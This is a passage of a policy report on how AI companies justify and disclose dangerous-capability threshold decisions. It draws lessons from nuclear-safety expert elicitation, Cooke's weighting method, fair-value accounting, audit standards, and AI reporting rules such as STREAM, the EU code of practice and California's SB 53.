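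People also agree less on what to do than on how good the evidence is. In an early pilot of GRADE, Atkins and colleagues (2005) had 17 people assess 12 medical questions. Agreement on the quality of the evidence ranged from no better than chance to very good across the questions. Agreement was poor on the balance of benefits and harms and on the recommendations. The assessors easily resolved most of their disagreements once they talked, perhaps because they had misunderstood each other or because some of them gave way.

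### The FDA's benefit-risk table

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a simpler table when it decides whether to approve a drug. The four rows cover the condition the drug treats, the current treatment options, the drug's benefits, and its risks and how to manage them. For each row, reviewers record the "evidence and uncertainties" in the first column and their "conclusions and reasons" in the second. A short summary then explains how they weighed everything.

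Putting uncertainties next to the evidence improves on GRADE's layout because readers who look up a trial result also see its limitations. The second column requires a reason for the verdict. The table marks the weighing of results, the determination and the acceptability of the risk as judgments. It does not require reviewers to justify their cut-offs or flag stand-in measures in the evidence column.

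The FDA's decision on aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, shows how much can depend on a proxy measure. The manufacturer had stopped two identically designed trials early because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. It later analysed more complete data and found that patients on the high dose had declined more slowly than those on a placebo in one trial but not in the other. The FDA's clinical reviewers found the positive trial persuasive, but its statistical reviewer did not. In November 2020, ten of eleven outside advisers voted against treating that trial as the primary evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain.

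In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab on a different basis. The drug clearly reduced amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brain, and the agency concluded that this was "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The reduction in plaque was measured, so it belongs in the evidence column. The inference from less plaque to slower decline was a judgment, which many specialists rejected, and the legal standard of "reasonably likely" sets no numerical threshold. Separate columns could show the public where the specialists disagreed with the agency, but could not settle who was right.

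## How nuclear and food safety regulators collect expert judgment

Regulators sometimes need a number that nobody has been able to measure. For example, very few reactors have melted down, so there is little data on how often a containment building would hold during a meltdown. Regulators therefore ask specialists to estimate probabilities. Since the 1980s they have developed expert elicitation, a set procedure for collecting and combining those estimates.

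In a formal elicitation, the organisers choose experts by stated criteria, train them to estimate probabilities, define each question carefully, and record each person's numbers and reasons. An organisation running a staff poll typically hands out a form and counts the answers. Formal elicitation still produces a judgment, but outsiders can see whose it was and how much the experts disagreed. They could not see this from an Anthropic survey whose lowest available answer was "<50%".

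### How the US nuclear regulator redid its reactor study

In February 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a draft of NUREG-1150, a study of severe accident risks at five American power plants. Critics sent about 800 pages of letters, and one of their main complaints was that NRC had no rigorous method for obtaining expert judgments. NRC introduced a new procedure for the second draft and kept it for the final version. NRC printed the criticisms and its replies in the appendices to *Severe Accident Risks* (1991).

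The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up seven panels of three to ten people whose expertise was recognised, for example through peer-reviewed publications. Each panel included people from the nuclear industry, universities, and the NRC or its contractors, but reviewers thought the panels had too many analysts and too few people with practical engineering experience.

**Disclosing interests.** NRC's advisory committee complained that most of the experts depended on NRC for money. NRC replied that about 30% of them were paid through the study, 45% through other NRC projects, and 25% by the industry. NRC was therefore funding about three quarters of the experts. This is a weakness, but the disclosure let readers take it into account.

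**Writing the question.** The NRC gave each panel written definitions of the issues, and the experts could add, drop or reword them. A good question has only one reasonable reading. For a workshop on Rift Valley fever, a livestock disease, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) planned to ask what proportion of infected animals arriving from abroad would be cleared for entry in a given year. This question is much harder to misread than one about whether border checks are "effective".

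When NRC collected expert judgments, some experts understood a question differently from their colleagues, and some definitions changed after the experts had answered, so staff adjusted the answers to fit. Reviewers objected that staff had not gone over the new calculations with the panel. NRC replied that it had discussed the adjustments with the experts in nearly all cases. It also published the original answers so readers could check what staff had changed.

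Decision analysts taught the experts about common errors such as overconfidence. The experts then practised on almanac questions, whose answers the trainers knew, because feedback on such questions can reduce some biases.

The experts had one to four months to study the evidence and run calculations. They then met to explain their methods but did not discuss their estimates, because people may unconsciously change their answers to fit in with a group. Afterwards, each expert usually gave probabilities in a private session with two project staff members, one trained in elicitation and one familiar with the subject.

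**Combining answers and recording dissent.** NRC gave every expert equal weight, and each expert checked the written record of their own judgment. NRC also published the individual answers. Its *Issues Important to Quantification of Risk* plots a separate curve for each of the six panellists who judged whether molten fuel would melt through the steel containment shell at the Peach Bottom plant, so readers can see whether the average reflects a shared view or a split.

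### Labelling the source of each number

Reviewers of the second draft also wanted to know which probabilities came from the panels and which from NRC's project staff. NRC responded with tables giving the source of each input for one plant, Surry in Virginia. The tables label the plant's expected rate of losing outside electrical power, about once in 13 years, as "data". They label the rate of a certain valve failure, about once in 1.8 million years, as "experts", and the top of that rate's range is about 80 million times the bottom.

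A second table covers the 71 questions in the model of how an accident at Surry would unfold. Project staff answered 17 of them, and the expert panels directly answered 8. Much of the judgment therefore came from staff, even though the study is famous for its panels, and NRC labelled it as staff judgment.

The NRC also wrote that because many of the inputs were subjective, the calculated risks "must also be considered subjective". This is correct, since putting opinions through an elaborate computer model does not turn them into measurements.

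The procedure was slow and expensive, and the NRC conceded that this might limit its use. It also agreed with reviewers that reproducibility was a concern, since a different panel might have given different numbers.

### Rules for earthquake panels

In the 1980s, two major studies used experts to estimate earthquake hazards at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States, and their results differed significantly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Department of Energy and an industry research institute then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), whose 1997 guidelines set out four levels of study, from simple to very demanding. The current version is NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018).

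In the more demanding studies, some experts argue for particular earthquake models at a workshop, while a separate team questions them and evaluates the evidence. The team then builds a model meant to capture the best estimate and the full range of technically defensible views. It must leave out views it considers indefensible rather than give them a tiny weight to look broad-minded. Peer reviewers follow the work throughout, and their review is complete only when they have written a closing letter. Participants can have conflicts of interest, but the organisers should document them.

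The guidelines also try to keep experts from aiming for a convenient answer. If a company has already chosen a reactor design certified to withstand a certain amount of shaking, NRC advises against showing the experts the actual hazard estimates partway through the study, because they might compare them with the design limit. They can instead see rescaled results that show which assumptions matter without showing whether the plant would pass. An AI company could similarly ask specialists what a model can do without telling them which answer would trigger stronger safeguards.

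The NRC acknowledges that no quantitative test can prove that a study has captured the full range of defensible views. Confidence in the result depends on whether the team followed the procedure and the reviewers endorsed it. This is a reasonable basis for trust, although even a careful team can reach a wrong result.

### Cooke's method, with three experts

EFSA's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) recommends formal elicitation because evidence is often limited and unaided expert judgment is often biased. It covers three methods, which differ mainly in how they combine answers. In the Sheffield method, experts discuss their private estimates and agree on a single distribution. In the Delphi method, they revise their answers over several anonymous rounds. Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do better on test questions.

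The organisers test experts on questions whose answers the organisers know and the experts do not. These test questions should resemble the real ones. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), for example, tested experts on past changes in food prices before asking about future ones. For each question, experts give a low, a middle and a high value, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below.

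Suppose three experts each answer ten test questions. If an expert's probabilities are right, then on average 0.5 of the ten true values should fall below the low value, 4.5 between the low and middle values, 4.5 between the middle and high values, and 0.5 above the high value. The information scores in this invented example are assumed, with higher scores for experts who give narrower ranges.

| Expert | True values in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Weight |
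|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, moderate ranges | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0.68 | 1.2 | 77% |
| B, very narrow ranges | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 0.014 | 2.0 | 3% |
| C, very wide ranges | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 21% |

The calibration score is roughly the probability that an expert whose stated probabilities were correct would do at least this badly by chance. To calculate it, let s be the share of true values that fall in an interval and p the share expected there. For N questions, the test statistic is 2N times the sum of s × ln(s/p) over the four intervals. For A, this is 20 × [0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05)], or about 1.50. A chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 1.50 about 68% of the time, so A's score is 0.68.

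Each expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their information score, divided by the sum of those products for all three experts. B gave the narrowest ranges but gets almost no weight, because half of the true values fell outside them. C is well calibrated but gave ranges too wide to be very useful.

Now suppose the experts' answers to the real question imply a 10%, 60% and 20% chance that a pump will fail within ten years. The plain average is 30%, and the weighted average is 13%. If just one more true value had fallen between B's middle and high values, B's weight would have risen to 16% and the weighted average to 20%.

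### Whether the weighting helps

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a comparison by Cooke and Goossens across 45 studies. Cooke's method of weighting experts beat equal weighting in 44 of them, and in 27 it beat both equal weighting and the single best expert. However, Cooke and Goossens scored the methods with the same questions and formula they had used to set the weights, which favours Cooke's method.

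Colson and Cooke (2017) ran a fairer test on 33 studies, setting the weights with 80% of the test questions and scoring the results on the rest. Cooke's weighting did better than equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies on a score that combines calibration and information. Equal weighting was better calibrated but produced much wider ranges. So Cooke's weighting probably helps when a decision-maker needs a narrower range and can accept somewhat less reliability. The NRC had chosen equal weights for its reactor study because many earlier studies had found they performed best.

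Critics also object that ten or so test questions are too few. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), Bolger and Rowe calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) notes the further criticisms that the weights are sensitive to the choice of test questions and that the calibration score is not a "proper" scoring rule, meaning one under which experts do best by reporting what they really believe.

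Finding suitable test questions is an added difficulty for AI. Nobody knows the true probability that a model would enable a catastrophe, but companies could ask specialists to predict the results of laboratory trials before seeing them. Accurate predictions would be some evidence of skill, though a laboratory trial is very different from a real attack.

### From hacking puzzles to the probability of an attack

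SaferAI has tried using elicitation to connect AI test scores with real-world risk. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity specialists how much a model would help a criminal group create and deploy malware after it had got into a large company's systems by email fraud. The researchers told the specialists that the group's chance of succeeding at this step without AI was 25%, an estimate from professional forecasters in another study.

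They then showed the specialists five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles listed with the time the fastest human team took to solve each one. For these five, the times ranged from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, the specialists estimated the group's chance of success if that task was the hardest the model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to read and answer, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise.

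Twenty people were invited, eleven accepted, and seven answered every question. Murray and colleagues then excluded two who had misunderstood the question, which left five complete sets of answers. The participants came from government bodies, companies, universities and think tanks, and included one of the paper's co-authors.

The specialists estimated that the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%. They estimated 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks. The second range matters more now that GPT-6 Astra has broken into real software.

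The average hides a sharp disagreement. The specialists worked in two separate groups, and on the fourth task, which had taken the fastest human team about four hours, they answered as follows:

| | First estimates | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% |
| Group B | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% |

The final answers averaged 48%, but nobody's answer was within six points of that. Discussion brought people within each group closer together but widened the gap between the groups' averages from 18 points to 25. With five people this may be chance, but it is the kind of conformity that the NRC tried to prevent by keeping estimates out of its meetings. Discussion can also correct misunderstandings, which is quite possibly why one participant went from 75% to 30% on the first task after talking to colleagues.

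The groups disagreed about what the puzzles show. Group A thought many criminal groups lack technical skill, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought real malware development involves many messy, connected problems that isolated puzzles leave out. In the researchers' six-step model of an attack, expected damage is proportional to the chance of success at this step. If nothing else changed, Group B's estimate would raise expected damage by about a third, while Group A's would more than double it.

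Participants may have disagreed partly because the question did not specify how good the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, or whether the model could solve the task every time or only once. Some participants also felt pushed towards higher estimates because the tasks came in order of difficulty. The 25% starting figure may have held estimates down.

SaferAI extended the approach in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (December 2025). Experts now give a range as well as a best guess, and have more time between the two rounds. They also have many more estimates to make, since a model with twenty uncertain quantities, each at five levels of AI ability, requires a hundred estimates per round.

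More time and clearer questions should reduce misunderstandings, but they will not show whether Group A or Group B was right about the puzzles. Murray and colleagues concluded that building more puzzles would not help either. They recommended tests closer to real attacks, such as uplift trials.

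## How company accounts disclose and audit estimates

Companies that publish accounts also have to estimate values nobody can observe, such as the price a private company's shares would fetch if sold today. They make these estimates at least once a year, under rules that require them to separate market prices from their own assumptions. Outside auditors check the results. Thousands of companies follow these rules, so researchers have been able to test how investors and managers respond to them.

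### Three levels of evidence for a price

Many assets appear in accounts at fair value, the price a seller would receive in an orderly sale on the date of the accounts. Under the international standard IFRS 13 and its American counterpart, ASC 820, companies sort fair values into three levels. The descriptions below follow ICAEW's *IFRS 13*, a guide from a British accountancy body:

| Level | What the value rests on | Typical example |
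|---|---|---|
| 1 | quoted prices for identical assets in an active market | shares listed on a stock exchange |
| 2 | other observable inputs, such as prices of similar assets | a bond that rarely trades, priced from similar bonds |
| 3 | unobservable inputs that the company develops itself | shares in a private company |

When a valuation mixes market prices with assumptions, as many do, the company has to classify the whole value at the level of its lowest-level significant input. One important assumption is enough to put the value in Level 3, even if every other input is a market price. By the same rule, an AI company's determination would count as a judgment whenever one opinion was decisive, however many test scores the company also used.

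### One mortgage security at Level 3

The IFRS Foundation, which publishes the international standards, works through the case of a company that owns a slice of a pool of home loans. Hardly anyone has traded the slice for nine months, so the company has to estimate the annual return that a buyer would demand. It builds its estimate from five parts:

| Part of the return | Percentage points | Basis |
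|---|---|---|
| Risk-free interest rate | 3.0 | market rate |
| Extra return that buyers wanted when the slice was issued | 2.5 | original price |
| Rise in that extra return since then | 7.0 | the most comparable index |
| Allowance for better loans than those in the index | −3.5 | trades nine months earlier |
| Allowance for how hard the slice is to sell | 3.0 | the company's best estimate, from sales of similar securities |
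| Total | 12.0 | |

Two brokers' quotes imply a return of 15–17%. The company cannot see how the brokers reached these figures and knows that the quotes do not reflect real trades, so it gives more weight to its own estimate of 12% and settles on 13%. If the brokers' range is represented by its midpoint, 16%, their quotes received a quarter of the weight. Another company could have given them half and used 14%.

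Suppose the slice will make a single payment of 100 in five years. Discounted at 13%, it is worth 100 ÷ 1.13⁵, or 54.3 today. It is worth 56.7 at the company's own rate of 12%, 51.9 at 14%, and 47.6 at the brokers' 16%. All four values are calculated correctly, but only one goes into the accounts.

Because the value is in Level 3, the company has to disclose more than it would for a market price:

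- figures for the significant assumptions, often as a range and an average
- a reconciliation of the opening and closing balances, with gains, losses, purchases, sales and transfers between levels
- how the company produces its valuations, including who is responsible for them
- how the value would respond to different assumptions

In the IFRS Foundation's sample accounts, the company's Level 3 mortgage securities rise from 105 million to 125 million over the year, despite losses of 23 million. The total rises because securities worth 60 million moved into Level 3 when trading in them largely stopped. The reconciliation lists the losses and the transfer separately, so readers don't mistake the increase for a gain.

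The ranges that companies disclose for their estimates are easy to misread. The sample accounts give the probability of default as 5–50%, with an average of 10%. That range covers different securities, some much safer than others, so it does not show how unsure the company is about any one of them.

The sample sensitivity note gives only the direction of each effect, such as a higher probability of default lowering the value. For financial assets, IFRS 13 also requires the company to disclose the size of the effect if other reasonable assumptions would change the value significantly. ASC 820 does not require this. For the mortgage slice, the amounts are more useful than the directions because they show how much the value depends on the assumed return, falling from 56.7 at 12% to 47.6 at 16%.

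### SoftBank's stake in OpenAI and Amazon's in Anthropic

SoftBank Group, a Japanese investment company, reported ¥23.5 trillion of investments in its Vision Fund business as of 31 March 2026. According to SoftBank Group's *Financial Report 2026* (2026), 87% of that was in Level 3, up from 70% a year earlier. Much of the increase came from OpenAI. *SoftBank profits soar to $32bn as OpenAI bet bears fruit* (Chiou, 2026) reported that SoftBank had invested $34.6 billion in OpenAI and valued its stake at $79.6 billion. The stake's value is about three fifths of the Level 3 total.

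SoftBank valued most of its Level 3 investments from recent transactions, adjusted for performance. A recent price is usually better evidence than a forecast, but SoftBank is also a buyer. In February 2026, it agreed to invest another $30 billion in OpenAI at a valuation of $730 billion. An investor with a large existing stake makes a paper gain when a new round sets a higher price, so the price other investors in the round will pay is a better check on the valuation.

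Where SoftBank discounted future cash flows, it used rates from 6.1% to 60.6%. In its sensitivity analysis, the company says that higher discount rates reduce the values and higher revenue multiples increase them, but it does not say by how much.

Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025 value the company's convertible notes in Anthropic, which are loans that can turn into shares, at $45.8 billion and classify them as Level 3. Amazon recorded its Anthropic preferred stock at $14.8 billion under a different rule, which starts from cost and adjusts it when the company observes a new price. It expected such an adjustment to add about $12 billion to the stock's recorded value in the next quarter. Two investments in the same company can therefore reflect its success at different times, and readers can follow this only because Amazon explains each method.

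### Whether investors and companies treat Level 3 differently

Song, Thomas and Yi (2010) compared American banks' share prices in 2008 with the assets per share that the banks reported at each level of the fair-value hierarchy. If investors fully trusted a reported value, each extra dollar of it should have added about a dollar to the share price. An extra dollar of Level 1 or Level 2 assets added nearly that much, but an extra dollar of Level 3 assets added about 70 cents. The discount was smaller at banks with stronger corporate governance, which suggests that investors cared about who supervised the estimates.

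The discount was partly due to the financial crisis. Goh and colleagues (2015) found that it narrowed between 2008 and 2011. Banks are also hard to study because they carry most of their loans at cost, and the banks with the most Level 3 assets may have had the worst loans. In *Who's the Fairest of Them All?* (2016), Lawrence, Siriviriyakul and Sloan avoided this problem by studying closed-end funds, which own little except investments carried at fair value. Investors in these funds valued Level 3 assets about as highly as the funds' other assets. So investors do not seem to discount assets just because they are labelled Level 3, though they may do so when they have other reasons to doubt the figures.

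There is stronger evidence that managers use their discretion to their own advantage. Ramanna and Watts (2012) studied goodwill, the amount a buyer pays for a business beyond the value of its identifiable assets. Companies have to write goodwill down when its value falls, but they estimate that value largely from their own forecasts. The study covered 124 American companies whose market value had been below their book value for two years running, a strong sign that their goodwill had lost value. About 70% of them recorded no write-down. Companies were more likely to avoid a write-down when it would have threatened the chief executive's pay or reputation, or the terms of the company's loans. The stock market may have undervalued some of these companies, but that wouldn't explain why write-downs were less common where managers had more reason to avoid them.

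Fund managers can use their discretion to report values that are too low as well as too high. Brown, Gredil and Kaplan (2019) found in *Do private equity funds manipulate reported returns?* that some poorly performing managers inflated their valuations while raising money for a new fund. Investors often detected this, and those managers were less likely to raise the money. The best performers seem to have understated their values, perhaps to avoid later disappointments.

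The choice of valuation method can affect an estimate as much as any bias. Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) examined 135 American start-ups with headline valuations above $1 billion and estimated that these valuations were on average 48% above fair value. A headline valuation is calculated as if every share were worth as much as the newest ones, which often carry protections that older shares lack. SoftBank allows for such differences in some of its valuations, but in others it assumes that all shares will convert into ordinary ones, for example when a company lists on a stock exchange.

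### Separate notes for judgments and for estimates

International rules also require companies to disclose their most important judgments separately from their most uncertain estimates. These requirements are now in paragraphs 27G and 31A of IFRS Foundation's *International Accounting Standard 8 Basis of Preparation of Financial Statements*. They were previously in paragraphs 122 and 125 of IAS 1, which IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 18 Presentation and Disclosure in Financial Statements* replaces for financial years that begin on or after 1 January 2027, or sooner if a company chooses.

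Paragraph 27G covers judgments about how to classify something. If a company sells goods and promises to buy them back, its managers must decide whether the deal is a sale or really a loan. Paragraph 31A covers assumptions about amounts, such as how many customers will claim on a warranty. An AI company makes a classification judgment when it accepts a laboratory quiz as a stand-in for making a weapon, and an assumption about an amount when it estimates how much a model would help a real attacker.

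Under paragraph 31A, companies have to disclose only the estimates that carry a significant risk of a material change within the next financial year. They might give the sensitivity of the figure, a range of reasonably possible outcomes, or the reasons for changing an earlier assumption. Level 1 values are exempt because changes in them, however large, don't result from a wrong assumption.

The judgment rule also applies when a company narrowly decides that it has no material uncertainty to report. A company must warn investors about material uncertainties that cast significant doubt on its survival. In 2014 the committee that interprets the international standards considered a company that had such doubts but concluded, after reviewing its plans, that no material uncertainty remained. The committee thought the company should still disclose the significant judgments behind that conclusion.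 This disclosure is mandatory in accounting, whereas Anthropic chose to make a similar one when it called its rule-out for Claude Opus 4.5 "less clear" than it would like.

Companies must also report how a changed estimate affects their figures. Amazon extended the assumed life of its servers from five years to six in 2024, then cut it back to five for some of them in 2025 because technology was developing faster. The 2025 change added $1.4 billion to its costs for the year and reduced its profit by $1.0 billion. A reader can use those amounts to work out what the profit would have been under the old assumption. The equivalent for an AI company would be to report its determination under both the old and the new wording of a threshold.

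### How an auditor tests an estimate

An auditor cannot look up the correct value of a Level 3 asset. The PCAOB oversees audits of companies listed in the United States, and its standard *AS 2501* gives auditors three ways to test an estimate, which they can use separately or together. The mortgage slice shows how each would work.

To test the company's process, the auditor checks its method, data and significant assumptions. For the slice, this could mean confirming that the index moved by seven points, that the earlier trades took place, and that the company had good reason to give the brokers so little weight. Auditors concentrate on assumptions that are open to manipulation, or where a small change would greatly alter the result. They also compare these assumptions with others in the accounts, which makes it harder for a company to assume that house prices will fall in one valuation and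 rise in another.

An auditor can test a company's estimate by building an independent one. Suppose the auditor concludes that a buyer would demand a return of 13.5–15.5%, which gives a value between 48.7 and 53.1. The company's figure of 54.3 is 1.2 above the top of that range, and the auditor treats the 1.2 as an error in the accounts. If the auditor's range had started at 12.5%, its top value would have been 55.5 and the auditor would have found no error. An auditor with a wide range will therefore rarely object, which is why the PCAOB requires the range to include only reasonable outcomes and to rest on sufficient evidence.

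Auditors can check an estimate against later events. If the company sells the slice for 50 two months after the date of its accounts, the sale is good evidence that 54.3 was too high, unless the market fell in the meantime. A later sale would be weaker evidence. METR used the same kind of evidence when it cited months of public use of Claude Opus 4.6 without a reported catastrophe.

Auditors also have to look for bias across all the estimates together. If each of a company's ten estimates is within a reasonable range but close to its most flattering end, no single estimate is an error, but the accounts as a whole are too optimistic.

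The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* on accounting estimates warns that auditors may anchor on the managers' figure and give too much weight to evidence that confirms it. American nuclear regulators try to prevent a similar problem by not showing earthquake experts the hazard results partway through a study, but auditors usually know the company's figure from the start.

Some estimates are also too uncertain for an audit to settle. Auditors focus on errors large enough to matter to investors, and a common rule of thumb sets that threshold at 5% of profit before tax. For SoftBank's latest year, that would be about ¥307 billion, or 2.4% of the value of its stake in OpenAI. A threshold of 1% of total assets, which may suit an investment company better, would be 4.8% of the stake's value. Nobody can value a private company that precisely. An auditor can establish that SoftBank's method was sound and its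 figure reasonable, but many other figures would have been reasonable too.

### Critical audit matters

American auditors long gave their conclusion in a short standard report that amounted to a pass or a fail. The PCAOB Investor Advisory Group's *Most Decision-Useful Critical or Key Audit Matters for 2023* recalls an earlier complaint that this standard wording did not reflect how much work and judgment went into an audit. The PCAOB kept the pass or fail but added critical audit matters to the report. The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* on the subject describes these as matters that auditors discussed, or should have discussed, with the company's audit committee, that concern material parts of the accounts, and that involved "especially challenging, subjective, or complex auditor judgment".

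The auditor names each critical audit matter, explains why it was difficult and describes how the audit dealt with it. According to the Center for Audit Quality's *Critical Audit Matters* (2020), the requirement applied to the largest companies for financial years ending on or after 30 June 2019 and to most others from December 2020. The PCAOB expects at least one critical audit matter in most audits. Its inspectors have found that some auditors of smaller companies did not accurately describe how they had addressed a matter, so this part of the report also needs checking.

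American auditors do not have to disclose where a company's estimate falls within the reasonable range. In Britain, KPMG voluntarily gave an indication of this in its audit report on Rolls-Royce's 2013 accounts, grading some of the company's estimates with terms such as "balanced" and "mildly optimistic". These grades are also judgments, but they give investors an outsider's view of the estimates themselves, while a description of the audit work mostly shows that the auditor checked them.

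In an experiment by Christensen, Glover and Wolfe (2014), business-school graduates read about a company with an uncertain estimate. Those who read about the estimate in a critical audit matter were more likely to decide against investing than those who read the same information in a note from management.

Researchers have found much less effect in real markets. Britain introduced a similar requirement in 2013 for some listed companies but not others. Gutierrez and colleagues (2018) compared the two groups before and after the change and found no significant effect on investors' reactions, audit fees or audit quality. Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson (2023), in *Why are expanded audit reports not informative to investors?*, found that companies had already disclosed, in earlier reports or calls with investors, most of the risks that auditors named. The new paragraphs may have been accurate and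 specific, but they gave investors little new information. Outsiders know much less about how AI companies reach their determinations, so a reviewer who named the hardest judgments might give them more new information.

American studies also find that investors react little, on average, to critical audit matters. But Burke and colleagues (2023) found that companies revised the notes to their accounts that these matters cited. Managers knew an auditor was about to draw attention to a particular estimate, and they changed how they explained it.

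## Reporting standards, laws and outside reviews for AI threshold decisions

Accountants have more exact rules for explaining an estimate than AI companies have for explaining a capability determination. AI companies have a voluntary checklist for reporting biology tests and some legal duties that date from 2025 and 2026. A few outside reviewers have also read the companies' private documents, mostly by invitation.

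### A checklist for biology tests

McCaslin and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, because system cards often give outsiders too little information to judge how good the tests were. The standard has 28 criteria in six categories, and comes with examples of reporting that its developers consider exemplary. The categories cover most of the points at which judgment enters a determination:

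| Category | What a company should report | Where judgment enters |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | the danger a test stands in for, and the score that would signal it | choice of test, cut-off |
| Test construction and grading | the number of questions, and how people wrote and graded the answers | choice of test |
| Elicitation | the model version, its safeguards, and the tools it had | test conditions |
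| Model performance | the scores and their uncertainty | very little |
| Baseline performance | how human experts did, and who they were | cut-off |
| Results interpretation | the conclusion and how the results support it | weighing of results, determination |

STREAM has separate categories for results and interpretation. The interpretation category includes what findings would have led the company to a different conclusion and whether its staff notably disagreed. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra would do well on baselines but badly on explaining what would have changed the conclusion.

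*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025, all published before the standard existed. They covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 models and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report included useful details that the other two lacked, so the companies could have improved their reports a good deal by copying one another. None did well at giving example test questions or fully listing the conditions under which the model took the tests. Companies have some reason to withhold questions, since a question about making a weapon may help an attacker, and published questions can end up in the training data of later models. The need to withhold test conditions, such as how many attempts a model was given, is less obvious.

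The first version of STREAM covers only benchmark tests, so it does not apply to Anthropic's planning trials, expert sessions or staff surveys. Anthropic could have met all 28 STREAM criteria for Claude Mythos 5.1 without documenting the expert sessions that its CB-2 decision depended on.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that completing a documentation checklist cannot show that a company's evidence supports its claim. It recommends that assessors ask whether the company has clearly defined what it is trying to measure, whether the measurements support the claim, and which assumptions rule out other interpretations. It calls for independent assessment when the consequences are severe, people dispute the assumptions, or an institution's incentives threaten a credible review. A decision about a biological weapons threshold meets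 all three conditions.

### Declaring the assumptions

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to identify and justify the main assumptions behind their evaluations. Examples include the assumptions that the company has thought of all the important threats, that its test is a valid stand-in for the real danger, and that it has drawn out the model's full ability. A company using a quiz on laboratory troubleshooting would have to write something like "we assume that a model which fails these questions cannot help an amateur make a weapon" and give its reasons. American intelligence analysts already work under a similar rule.

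Barnett and Thiergart go further than the intelligence agencies. They think that many of these assumptions cannot currently be well justified, and that regulators should halt development if a developer fails to justify them. If regulators acted on both positions, they would stop much of the current work at the leading companies.

Requiring developers to declare their assumptions is useful even without the halt, and may work better without it, because a developer who knows that a weak assumption will stop a project has a strong reason to make it sound solid. But a company that faces no consequences can admit that its assumptions are weak and release the model anyway. A compromise would be to require stronger safeguards when an important assumption lacks support, which is roughly what Anthropic did voluntarily for Claude Opus 4.

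### What the EU code asks for

The most detailed official requirements are in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Companies choose whether to sign it, but signatories can use it to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires a model report for each of the most capable models. The company sends this to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The report has to include:

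- a detailed justification for considering the model's risks acceptable, including the safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- how the company decided to go ahead, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision
- the results of all relevant evaluations, with an account of how the company ran and scored them and drew out the model's abilities
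- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- the uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model

The code does not require a company to identify which steps in its justification depend on judgment, but it comes closer to doing so than any of the American rules. It treats test results and the justification for a decision as separate items, and the random samples let officials form their own view of how a model behaved. A company must also involve independent evaluators unless its model is similar to one already shown to be safe or it cannot find qualified evaluators. Signatories must define their risk tiers in measurable terms but may express their estimates of risk in words.

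The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They can remove commercially sensitive information from it. AI Office officials might therefore know why a company considered a result "sufficiently close" to a cut-off when the public does not.

### California's ban on misleading statements

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, relies more on publication. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and say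 how far outside evaluators were involved. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The last duty applies to changes like Anthropic's rewording of the CB-2 threshold. It ensures that outsiders learn of a change and the company's reasons for it, but the company does not have to convince anyone that those reasons are sound or say what it would have decided under the old wording.

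SB 53 also forbids developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban does not cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

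The invented company with scores of 57% and 63% would probably be misleading people if it published only the 57% and wrote that its tests had shown the model to be harmless. If it published both scores and wrote that, in its judgment, the model fell short, it would comply with the ban. It is harder to say whether the ban would cover a company that publishes both scores and states flatly that the model "does not cross the threshold". This presents an opinion as a fact, but it is hard to prove false when the threshold depends on an undefined word such as "significantly", so a vague threshold gives a company some protection against the ban.

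The good-faith exception gives companies a mild incentive to present their judgments as judgments and give reasons for them. If a claim turns out to be wrong, a company can more easily defend it as honest and reasonable if it did this than if it simply asserted the claim. But the law does not require companies to do so.

### New York's law and the White House accord

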